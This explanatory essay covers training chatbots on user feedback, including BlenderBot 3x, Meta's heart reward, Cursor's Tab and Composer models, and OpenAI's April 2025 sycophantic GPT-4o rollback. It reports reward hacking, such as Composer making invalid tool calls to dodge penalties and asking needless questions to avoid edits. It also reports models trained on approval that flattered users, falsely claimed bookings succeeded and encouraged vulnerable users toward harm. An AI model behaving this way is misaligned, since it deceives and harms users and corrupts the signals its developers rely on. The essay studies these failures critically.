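Removing both users and messages worked best against most kinds of troll, and lowered performance by only one percentage point when there were no trolls. In the main test, this method caught 83% of the troll messages, but only 54% of the messages it removed came from trolling.

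In the last row, all three filters made the classifier worse. Ju and colleagues call these users "gaslight trolls" and think the filters may have failed because the data contained no correctly labelled examples of such subtle messages. That may not be the whole explanation, because the filter that removed whole users removed 63% of the troll data and no other data, yet the error rate still rose from 21% to 38%.

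The method also relies on most labels being right, and the researchers did not test what happens when they aren't. In the main test, half the users reversed 80% of their labels, so 40% of all labels were wrong. If such trolls made up more than 62.5% of users, most labels would be wrong, and the filter would probably start removing the helpers. The same problem can arise without trolls. If most users believed that Sydney was the capital of Australia, their votes would make the votes for Canberra look suspicious.

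A troll who usually behaves well and saves false labels for a single target is also hard to catch, because trust based on past behaviour gives some protection. If someone's honest labels average 0.9 and one false label scores 0.2 on its own, the combined score with α at 0.5 is 0.55. The false label therefore stays, although scoring the message alone would have caught it.

Ju and colleagues also tried their approach on 527 real messages from 81 BlenderBot 3 conversations. Considering a user's other messages again worked better than judging each message alone. But this test covered only rude or otherwise poor messages, which are easier to find than dishonest votes.

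### From votes to BlenderBot 3x

Users had voted on so few messages that Xu and colleagues trained a reward model to label the rest. It learned from single messages marked good or bad, rather than from pairs of answers as in the Bradley–Terry model. They tested it on messages about which three crowdworkers had all agreed:

| Training data for the reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Users' votes | 80.7% |
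| Users' votes, after removing inconsistent users | 82.0% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements | 88.8% |
| Crowdworkers' judgements and filtered votes | 89.2% |

Filtering out inconsistent users helped much less here than it had in SafetyMix, probably because far fewer than half of the real voters were trolls. Paying people to judge messages made a bigger difference. In a related test, fewer than 2,000 crowdworker judgements produced a more accurate reward model than about 80,000 votes from users. The comparison favours the crowdworkers, because crowdworkers also decided which test answers were correct, and users may have wanted something different.

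Xu and colleagues then retrained the chatbot. On messages the reward model labelled good, they used ordinary next-token prediction. On bad ones, they used the Cringe loss, which Adolphs and colleagues introduced in 2022. For each token in a bad message, this method picks another token to which the model assigns a high probability at that point, and trains the model to rank it above the original. If a bad message names Sydney as Australia's capital, the method might pick "Canberra" as the alternative, which improves the model, or "Melbourne", which trains it to favour another wrong city.

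The researchers compared several ways of using the votes on the 3-billion-parameter version. They scored its replies with the reward model and by how closely the words matched replies written by experts.

| Added training | Scored good by the reward model | Word overlap with experts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 16.5 |
| Users' votes, used directly | 85.1% | 15.2 |
| Labels from a reward model trained only on users' votes | 89.5% | 16.8 |
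| Labels from the full reward model | 90.4% | 17.5 |
| The same, then a second round on the model's new replies | 94.5% | 17.8 |

The votes were too few and too noisy to help much when used directly. They helped more once a reward model had learned a general pattern from them and applied it to every message. A second round, in which the retrained model wrote new replies and the reward model labelled them, helped again. This fits the evidence from Swamy and colleagues that a model gains from training on its own recent answers. The reward model's scores probably exaggerate the improvement, because that model also produced the labels, and the overlap with experts rose only a little.

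For the full 175-billion-parameter model, the researchers ran three rounds and named the result BlenderBot 3x. Crowdworkers judged 85.3% of BlenderBot 3's replies good, and the share rose to 88.7% after the first round, 90.9% after the second and 94.4% after the third. The reward model had failed to catch faults such as repeated phrases and missing punctuation, so before the second round the researchers added hand-written rules to detect them.

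Crowdworkers made this comparison on 213 conversations, all harmless up to that point. Crowdworkers had also supplied the most useful labels for the reward model, so the result mainly shows that the training produced replies they like. The public's votes were less decisive. Over 957 live conversations, users liked 3.47% of BlenderBot 3x's messages and disliked 1.40%, compared with 2.12% and 1.63% for BlenderBot 3. Users also flagged BlenderBot 3x's messages as nonsensical slightly more often than BlenderBot 3's, though the numbers were small.

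Training on good and bad labels did not make the model safer when users provoked it. In the most hostile conversations, a safety classifier rated 64.2% of the small model's replies safe before this training and 59.8% afterwards. Xu and colleagues suggest that the reward model measured too many qualities besides safety, and that some messages it labelled good were unsafe.

The researchers fixed the problem by replacing the bot's unsafe replies with polite suggestions to change the subject and training the model to imitate these examples. When every example used the same sentence, the model started changing the subject in harmless conversations too, and the share of its replies that the reward model scored as good fell to 39.7%. The researchers then varied the wording and used the Cringe loss to discourage such replies in harmless conversations. This version was safe 99.6% of the time in the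 most hostile conversations, and the share of replies scored as good returned to 90.4%. The model needed examples of safe replies, which a thumbs-down could not provide, and negative feedback to learn when not to use them.

### Scale and secrecy since then

BlenderBot 3 was a research demonstration, and its faults, such as ignoring a question or repeating itself, were often obvious to users. Current chatbots make fewer mistakes of this kind, and their remaining errors are harder for an ordinary user to notice. Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 that people find it harder to give useful feedback as models overtake them in more areas.

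Commercial chatbots can also collect votes from far more people. This reduces the effect of careless clicks, but not of errors that many users share, such as disliking replies that correct them.

Meta released BlenderBot 3's conversations, the users' votes and the crowdworkers' judgements, so anyone can check how often users and independent raters disagreed. Xu and colleagues noted that academic researchers had no such access to data from commercial chatbots, and that OpenAI had published no paper explaining how ChatGPT worked. Outsiders still have to rely on OpenAI's account of how reliable the clicks behind ChatGPT's April 2025 update were.

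## Products trained on their users' reactions

Meta and the code editor company Cursor have described how they train current products on users' reactions. Meta used the hearts that people leave on a chatbot's messages, and Cursor used what programmers did with the code its models wrote. The companies themselves measured the gains reported below.

### Hearts on Meta AI's replies

People using the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a reply and add a heart. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta turned these hearts into a reward. The researchers preferred hearts to thumbs partly because hearts better predicted whether people came back. A 10-percentage-point higher share of replies with a heart on someone's first day went with 8% higher odds that they were still active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is only a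 correlation, and people who already like the chatbot probably leave more hearts and return more often.

About 0.1% of replies received a heart. The researchers collected a million replies, chosen so that 10% had one, and trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict whether a reply would get a heart. Its average score on a fixed set of prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with changes in the rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta had not trained those versions to earn hearts, so the correlation doesn't show that the score stays reliable once a model is trained to raise it.

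The researchers then trained a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. It wrote four answers to each prompt, and training moved it towards the answer that scored best. The heart model scored the answers to some prompts, and reward models for helpfulness and safety, both trained on annotators' judgements, scored the answers to others. The researchers kept the weights for helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3 and varied the weight on hearts. Each run took one to two days and used hearts that Meta had already collected, so the chatbot did not change as people used it.

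Meta tested three versions on live users, with at least a million prompts for each. The last four rows of the table come from separate measurements of the same models.

| | No weight on hearts | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearts per million replies | 1,000 | 1,097 | 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Mistaken refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
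| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The rate of heart reactions rose by 9.7% with the smaller weight (95% confidence interval about 1% to 19%) and by 28% with the larger one (19% to 37%). Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent, although one person can send many, so the true uncertainty is probably greater.

The reported helpfulness losses of 4% and 16% mean little because the scale's zero is arbitrary. If the scores are ordinary Bradley–Terry rewards, a drop of 0.25 means that annotators would prefer the original model's answer about 56% of the time. At the smaller weight, the drop of 0.07 means they would prefer it about 52% of the time.

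The main change was a more cheerful tone. The model also learned to say goodbye. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average reply to receive one. With the larger weight on hearts, the model sometimes ended conversations for no reason. When one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye turn after turn. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Han and colleagues limited the problem by choosing a smaller weight. They suggest that a future version could reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high.

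### Accepted suggestions at Cursor

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

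0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also takes account of the suggestion's size. Otherwise a few obvious characters would earn as much as a long and useful edit.

The training method needs suggestions made by the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor has to release the new version and collect users' reactions, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that the resulting model makes 21% fewer suggestions than the old one and that users accept them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, assuming both models had the same number of chances to make one. The benefit came from leaving out suggestions users would have rejected. If users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, they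 would now see 79, accept 30 and reject 49 instead of 70.

Fixed examples of good edits don't easily teach a model when to suggest nothing. GitHub also found that supervised fine-tuning could not explicitly teach its edit-suggestion model what makes a suggestion bad, so it used reinforcement learning with a large reasoning model as the judge. Negative feedback can therefore come from a model as well as from users' live reactions.

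### A coding agent updated every five hours

Cursor also trains Composer, a model that carries out whole programming tasks by reading files, editing code and running commands. Developers usually train such models in simulated coding environments. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, published in March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Cursor therefore collects billions of tokens from real use, converts users' responses into rewards, updates the model and tests it before release. The cycle takes about five hours.

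In a live comparison, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often after this training, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. The account doesn't give the starting rates or the number of users, so it is hard to tell how much the first two changes mattered or how precisely Cursor measured them.

The short cycle keeps the training data close to what the current model writes. Lanchantin and colleagues got nearly all the benefit of fresh answers with only occasional updates, but they scored answers with a program or a fixed reward model. Jackson and colleagues say that rewards from real use are noisy and need large batches. They also say that training on an older version's output would increase the risk of over-optimisation, but they report no test of a slower cycle.

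Composer exploited its reward in two ways. The first involved tool calls, the instructions in a set format that it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Suppose success earned 1, failure earned −1, and Composer had a 20% chance of completing a task. Trying would earn −0.6 on average, while an invalid call would bring no penalty. Composer therefore learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, until Cursor began counting them as failures.

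Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. Tab's reward deliberately gives a zero for suggesting nothing, which is often the right choice for a tool that interrupts people as they type, but a user who asks an agent to change code usually wants it changed. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and less, and adjusted the reward.

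Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is more likely to be caught in live use, because real users notice when a model fails to do the work, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. This holds only for faults that users can see and that affect the reward. The reward had encouraged the excessive questions, for example, and Cursor caught them by monitoring the rate of edits. Reward hacking also occurs when rewards come from software tests instead of live feedback. Cursor found it when training a later model, Composer 2.5, with such tests on 25 times as many artificial tasks as its predecessor.

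### Who reacts

Most people never press a feedback button. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) examined about 6,300 conversations that 372 users held with Cider Chat, a coding assistant, over nine weeks. Users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down to only 0.6% of the turns, and those turns came from 2% of the conversations. BlenderBot 3's users voted on fewer than 5% of messages. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which uses thumbs data from Anthropic's Claude, cautions that the people who vote are a self-selected group and may do so mostly when a reply was notably good or bad.

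This matters more when a developer treats silence as a negative label, as Meta did. Suppose two replies are equally good, but one in a hundred readers of the first leaves a heart, compared with one in a thousand readers of the second, who are busy fixing a spreadsheet. A model that predicts hearts will score the first reply ten times as high, because its score combines how much people like a reply with how likely they are to react at all.

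On Meta AI, hearts were most common in conversations about personal writing, recommendations and what Han and colleagues call "AI bonding". In the live test, the rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The same model answers everyone, so people who leave hearts in these conversations also influence the tone of replies to people who never do.

This problem is much smaller for Tab, because a programmer who sees a suggestion has to accept it or carry on without it, so almost every suggestion shown produces a label. Cursor still learns nothing about suggestions that Tab didn't make, and people who use the editor all day supply far more of the data than occasional users.

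### Looking for feedback in what users write next

Users who ignore the feedback buttons often react in their next message, by complaining, rephrasing the request or saying thanks. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, looked for these reactions in two public collections of conversations. WildChat came from a free service for using OpenAI's GPT models, and LMSYS from a site where people compare chatbots. They labelled just over a hundred conversations by hand and found feedback, most of it negative, in more than half of users' later messages.

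Finding feedback automatically was harder. The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini instructions and examples and asked it to label every message after the first. It found only 36% of the messages that contained feedback, and 39% of the messages it flagged contained none. When it also had to classify feedback as positive or negative, it was right 55% of the time.

Even feedback that a program identifies correctly may be a poor guide to what a model should do. Liu and colleagues show a real conversation in which a user got a chatbot to give a harmful answer that its safeguards should have blocked, and then praised it. In the LMSYS data, many of the prompts that led to praise were attempts to get around safeguards in this way. A developer who rewarded every praised answer would train the model to comply with such attempts. Meta's heart model had a related bias, because users rarely leave hearts on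 refusals, even justified ones. Filtering the training data barely helped, so Meta relied on the separate safety reward, and safety violations still rose slightly.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback in the logs could improve two older models, Vicuna-7B and Mistral-7B. One method used only the direction of the feedback, making praised answers more likely and criticised answers less likely. The others had GPT-4o-mini write new answers for the models to imitate. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, and WildBench has longer, more detailed requests from real users. Higher scores are better on both.

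| Training | Vicuna, MT-Bench | Vicuna, WildBench | Mistral, MT-Bench | Mistral, WildBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 26.0 | 3.09 | −19.0 |
| Praise and criticism only | 6.15 | 24.3 | 5.08 | 11.7 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 28.7 | 5.96 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that led to criticism | 6.38 | 28.0 | 5.77 | 51.7 |
| The same, written with the criticism in view | 6.86 | 23.4 | 6.32 | 31.8 |

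Most of Mistral's gain on WildBench came from imitating a stronger model, which needed no user feedback. Training on new answers that used the content of the criticism gave the best results on short questions, but on detailed questions it did much worse than training on the other new answers. A likely reason is that a follow-up often adds a requirement the user hadn't mentioned. If someone asks for a plot and then asks for a label on one axis, a model trained to include the label from the start learns to guess at unstated wishes. That may help with a vague request, but it is less likely to help when the user has already described what they want in detail.

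Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, had more success with a method that needs no labels. They show the model the user's next message and measure how this changes the probability of each token in the original answer:

signal = log(probability after seeing the next message / probability before)

Training then makes tokens with a positive signal more likely and those with a negative signal less likely. If a user asks for "yes or no" and then complains about getting a full sentence, the extra words get a negative signal. An unrelated follow-up changes the probabilities very little, so the model learns almost nothing from it.

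The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on 14,000 WildChat conversations that others had selected because they contained feedback. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose from 49.3% to 51.9%, and its score on an instruction-following test rose from 83.9 to 85.0. With the same number of randomly chosen conversations, the gains were about half as large, and the score on difficult mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also reports gains from feedback in stored conversations. It predicts larger gains from continual training on a live product, but does not test that prediction.

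The method depends on the user being right. Suppose a model correctly names Canberra as Australia's capital, and the user replies that it is Sydney. If that reply lowers the model's probability for "Canberra" from 0.9 to 0.3, the signal is log(0.3/0.9), or about −1.1, and training makes the correct answer less likely. A model that kept its answer after reading the reply would be much safer to train this way. Kleine Buening and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot tell benign feedback from adversarial feedback. The method can also change a model quickly. When another model played a user who wanted short, casual answers, the trained model beat the original more than 85% of the time by that user's standards after only 50 interactions.

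### Reply length and joy

A developer can also ignore the content of a user's reply and measure only its length or mood. Pang, Roller and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tried this with 3.1 million BlenderBot messages and the replies to them. They trained programs to predict several features of the user's next message. The chatbot, which they left unchanged, then wrote 20 candidate answers, and one of the programs picked the answer most likely to produce the desired reaction.

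Crowdworkers compared the chosen answers with the chatbot's usual ones. In the table, the lead is the percentage of comparisons won minus the percentage lost. GPT-3.5 judged whether answers were controversial or unfriendly.

| Reaction the program tried to produce | Lead (points) | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (usual answers) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
| Any reply at all | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
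| A reply of at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| A positive reply of at least 5 words | +6.5 | 9.5% | 6.0% |
| A joyful reply of at least 5 words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Choosing answers just to get a reply made the chatbot more controversial without making it better. Pang and colleagues suggest that provoking people is one way to keep them talking. Aiming for long replies produced the answers crowdworkers liked best, but also slightly more unfriendly ones. That increase could be due to chance, since the percentages appear to be based on about 200 answers. Aiming for joyful replies halved the share of controversial answers, but the researchers point out that a chatbot that avoids controversy may also avoid serious subjects, such as social injustice.

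### Code that stays and replies that please

These results support distinguishing reactions that depend on what happened when someone used an answer from reactions that express pleasure at reading it. The evidence is indirect because none of the studies trained the same model on each kind of reaction and compared the results.

Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, describe two measures that Cursor uses to test changes to the software around its models. The first is the share of an agent's code that remains in the user's project after fixed periods of time. For the second, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether the user was satisfied. A user who moves on to the next feature is probably satisfied, while one who pastes in an error report from a crashed program is not. The crash is evidence about the code that doesn't depend on the user's mood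 or on how confidently the agent described its work.

A heart reaction records only how someone felt about a reply at that moment. Han and colleagues found that their heart model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style. Tone matters to users, and Pang and colleagues' results suggest that aiming for pleasant reactions can make a chatbot less hostile. But a developer who wants accurate answers needs a different training signal for accuracy.

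Accepting a suggestion falls between the two, because a programmer usually accepts code before running it. Acceptance also depends on the programmer. Cursor describes a study in which junior developers were more likely to accept Tab's suggestions, while senior developers were more likely to accept code from agents. Whether code stays in a project is a better test, but it still depends on someone noticing what is wrong. Code that runs normally but has a security hole counts as a success until someone finds the hole, which can take years.

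## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model, within days of releasing it because the chatbot had become sycophantic, telling people what they wanted to hear at the expense of accuracy or their own interests. The update's training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong, and journalists later reported how the company had decided to release the update.

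OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users complained almost at once. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", as Hill and Valentino-DeVries report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives with every conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

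In its longer account, published on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that besides flattering users, the model also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It added that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to the company's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

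### How the balance of rewards changed

OpenAI's reward signals measure, among other things, whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's published rules for model behaviour), and whether users like it. The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

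OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change "may have played a part" in making the model sycophantic once they were combined. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and thinks the new reward from clicks probably amplified the shift. It had also seen ChatGPT's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory does so in general.

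An invented example shows how a modest weight on approval can have a large effect. Someone asks about a weak business plan. A frank answer explains the flaws, and a flattering one praises the idea. The primary reward gives the frank answer 1.0 and the flattering answer 0.6. The approval reward gives them 0 and 2.0. If w is the weight on approval, each answer's total reward is

(1 − w) × primary reward + w × approval reward

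The last column of the table applies the earlier formula for the ideal policy, using InstructGPT's β of 0.02 and a reference model that gives the two answers equally often.

| Weight on approval | Frank answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | How often the ideal policy flatters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.60 | Almost never |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.03% |
| 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 98% |

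The ranking reverses once w passes one-sixth. At 0.2, the primary reward still has four times the weight of approval, but the flattering answer wins because the two answers differ much more in user approval than in primary reward. Suppose two teams each make a change that adds 0.1 to the weight on approval. The model would stay frank if OpenAI tested either change alone, but with both it would flatter nearly every time. The switch would be less abrupt in a real training run, but this is one way that changes that look harmless separately could cause trouble together.

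Everyone in this example votes honestly. The damage comes from treating users' enjoyment of an answer as a measure of how good the advice was.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries give a simpler explanation than OpenAI's. They report that the teams investigating the update found they had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. In its first post, OpenAI also blamed too much focus on "short-term feedback". But OpenAI hasn't published the weights, or a comparison of the same model trained with and without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much of the change came from users' clicks.

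The new reward is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the version that OpenAI restored was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT "too sycophant-y and annoying", and the restored version, from late March, was one of them. Since March, he and other company leaders had been receiving emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI kept the March version because it was better than earlier ones at mathematics, science and coding. User feedback may still have contributed to the earlier sycophancy, since OpenAI's first post describes learning from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a regular part of training.

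### Why the tests did not stop the release

OpenAI had four kinds of check before a release:

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed prompts | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on subjects such as suicide and health | Among the best of the candidate versions |
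| Trial on a small number of users | Thumbs, choices between two answers, how much people used the chatbot | Users liked it |
| Hands-on testing by staff | Whether the model felt right in conversation | Some testers thought it felt slightly off |

None of the launch tests measured sycophancy, although the Model Spec included an instruction to avoid it. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. A test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one for its own models in 2022. Within days of the rollback, VentureBeat pointed readers to "syco-bench", a new test by the developer Tim Duffy.

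The trial on users could not make up for the missing test, because it used much the same standard as the new reward. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up by flattering people would do well in a trial that counted thumbs-up. The trial may even have made the problem worse, because picking the best of several models by a biased score is a form of optimisation, much like picking the best of several replies in the experiments of Shapira and colleagues. Engineers had built many candidate versions and tried a handful on users. The one they chose, known inside the company as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back each day.

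The staff's doubts were better evidence because staff applied a different standard. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, told the Times that the team had said HH felt off. It was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI described a weaker warning, saying that testers did not explicitly raise sycophancy and that some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

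OpenAI then had to choose between favourable numbers and a few people's impressions. It released the model because the trial users had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call". The numbers also mattered commercially, since by April 2025 the share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure for the team that runs ChatGPT.

### Whether people prefer flattering answers

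The trial users' taste seems common. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, ran two experiments on advice about personal conflicts. In the first, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute taken from a Reddit forum, where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read an AI answer that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o. The researchers had instructed it to treat the person's actions as either justified or unjustified.

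The table shows how people's answers differed after they had dealt with the approving AI, compared with the critical one.

| | Imagined dispute | Own dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the AI's answers | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in the AI's competence | +6% | +8% |
| Trust in the AI's morals | +6% | +9% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |
| Belief that they had been in the right | +62% | +25% |
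| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −28% | −10% |

Quality ratings differed by only about half a point on a seven-point scale, but training can greatly amplify a small, consistent difference. People also couldn't easily tell which kind of advice they had received. They described the approving AI as objective or fair about as often as the critical one.

In the second experiment, however, the researchers instructed the critical AI to treat the person's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The results therefore show that people prefer approval to condemnation, but not how they would have rated a tactful answer that considered both sides. The researchers also chose ambiguous conflicts for this experiment, so some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The first experiment gives better evidence of bad advice, because Reddit's readers had at least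 agreed on who was at fault.

Cheng and colleagues also tested how often 11 existing models take the user's side. When people asked for general advice, the models endorsed their actions 47% more than human advisers did. On 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, the models said the writer was not in the wrong 51% of the time on average. The 51% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models chose between two verdicts and guessing would have given 50%. The version of GPT-4o tested dated from November 2024, five months before the failed update. Experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) also saw sycophancy as an industry-wide problem that would take substantial changes to training to fix.

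Votes on a live product show a similar preference. *Who's in Charge?* examined over 500,000 rated interactions with Claude from late 2024 to late 2025, using a language model to find conversations that could lead people to false beliefs, to moral judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions that went against their values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's belief that others were persecuting them. In others, it called a user's partner "toxic" or wrote personal messages that the user seemed to send word for word. All three kinds of conversation received a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation.

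These votes don't prove that the risky advice caused the approval. Each vote applied to a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a different reply. But the pattern held across subjects, so it can't be explained only by some topics attracting both more praise and more risky advice.

Approval fell when users could see the harm. Some people sent messages that Claude had drafted and regretted it, with comments such as "it wasn't me". Conversations with signs that users had acted against their own values got far fewer thumbs-up than average. But where users had apparently come to believe something false, approval stayed above average, presumably because they still believed it. Asking for ratings later might therefore catch advice that people come to regret, but it would do much less to catch false beliefs that they still hold.

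The researchers also tested a reward model of the kind Anthropic uses in training, which had learned to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They took 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 answers to each, and selected those the reward model scored highest. Stronger selection barely changed the share of disempowering answers, although the language model that classified the answers was inconsistent, which could hide a small effect. A primary reward that is neutral in this way does not counteract a second reward that favours flattery. If the primary reward in the invented example had scored both answers equally, any positive weight on approval would have put the flattering one ahead.

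### Training on simulated approval

None of these studies trained a model on the approval they measured. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, did so months before the ChatGPT incident, with simulated users, because testing harmful advice on real people would have been unethical as well as expensive. Their method had five steps:

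1. Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model that had already had safety training, talks to simulated users.
2. A second language model plays each user and rates the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations count as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down.
4. Training makes the first group of answers more likely and the second group less likely.
5. The new model talks to more users, and the cycle repeats until ratings stop rising.

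The researchers used four settings, and harmful behaviour appeared in each within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, users wanted support for a bad habit and rated the model highly for giving it, so the model learned to encourage them. When a fictional pharmacist with a gambling problem proposed taking medicine from work to sell, the model called her plan "clever". In the booking setting, the booking software always failed, and users could not see the error. The model learned to claim that the booking had gone through or to talk people out of the trip. In the third setting, it learned to leave out the risks when people asked whether to try something harmful. In the fourth, it agreed with users' political views, however extreme.

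Not everyone who talks to a therapy chatbot rewards bad advice, so the researchers repeated the experiment with only 2% of users doing so. Each user came with a short description, and the descriptions of the 2% suggested that they were gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The model learned to give harmful encouragement to these users and continued to give the others suitable advice.

A hypothetical example shows why training has this result. Suppose gullible users rate encouragement 9 and honest advice 5, while everyone else rates them 2 and 8. If 2% of users are gullible, a model that encouraged everyone would average 5.8 points less per conversation than one that always gave honest advice. A model that encouraged only the gullible users would average 0.08 points more. Training on approval pushes towards even this small gain, so being in the minority protects vulnerable users only if the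 model can't distinguish them from other users. The change would barely show in the average rating.

The clue doesn't have to be obvious. In further experiments, half of the users rewarded harmful answers. When the only other difference between the two groups was their favourite colour, the model learned to use it to tell them apart. When both groups began their conversations identically, the model had to rely on how each user replied. It then gave harmful answers in 75% of conversations with users who rewarded them and 20% with the rest.

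A model usually knows nothing about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. But a chatbot that remembers its users has many clues about the person it is answering, which may be one reason OpenAI found that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse.

Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. They mixed standard safety data into the training, but this had little effect on the therapy model, even when it made up as much as 75% of the total. They also had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training. The four versions of this filter they tried often reduced the harm, but none was best in every setting. In the booking setting, the filter stopped the model from lying about reservations, but the model learned to steer people away from booking instead. The filter often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that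 users couldn't see the errors.

The study shows what training can do if some users vote this way, but not how many do. The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings in which they expected problems. The models were also small by today's standards, although the same behaviour appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters. OpenAI combined the clicks with other rewards when it trained ChatGPT, whereas the experiment is closer to training on approval alone.

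### What OpenAI changed

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality, even when user trials look good. It planned to give more weight to hands-on testing and, for some releases, to invite volunteers to try the model early. These changes address the main failure in April, which was that the company had no measure of sycophancy to weigh against the favourable trial results.

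However, a launch test can catch harmful behavior only if it covers the situations where that behavior appears. Williams and colleagues ran their harmful models through two existing tests for sycophancy. One measures whether a hint about what the user believes changes the model's accuracy on quiz questions. The other measures whether the model gives kinder feedback on a piece of work, such as a poem, when the user claims to like it or to have written it. Most of the harmful models scored about the same as they had before training. When 2% of users rewarded bad advice, the scores did not change at all. Adding safety data to the training improved the therapy model's results on such tests, but the model still gave harmful advice. A developer could catch more by testing a model on the kinds of conversation it was trained on, including conversations with vulnerable users.

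OpenAI's first post also promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. If the company measures satisfaction by whether people return, a flattering model could still score well. People came back to HH more often than to the other candidates, and Cheng and colleagues' participants were more eager to return to the AI that approved of them.

The rollback restored the late-March version of ChatGPT, which was also sycophantic. The Times found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Newspaper reporting can't establish how far the chatbot caused each crisis, and the withdrawn version was in use for only a few days.

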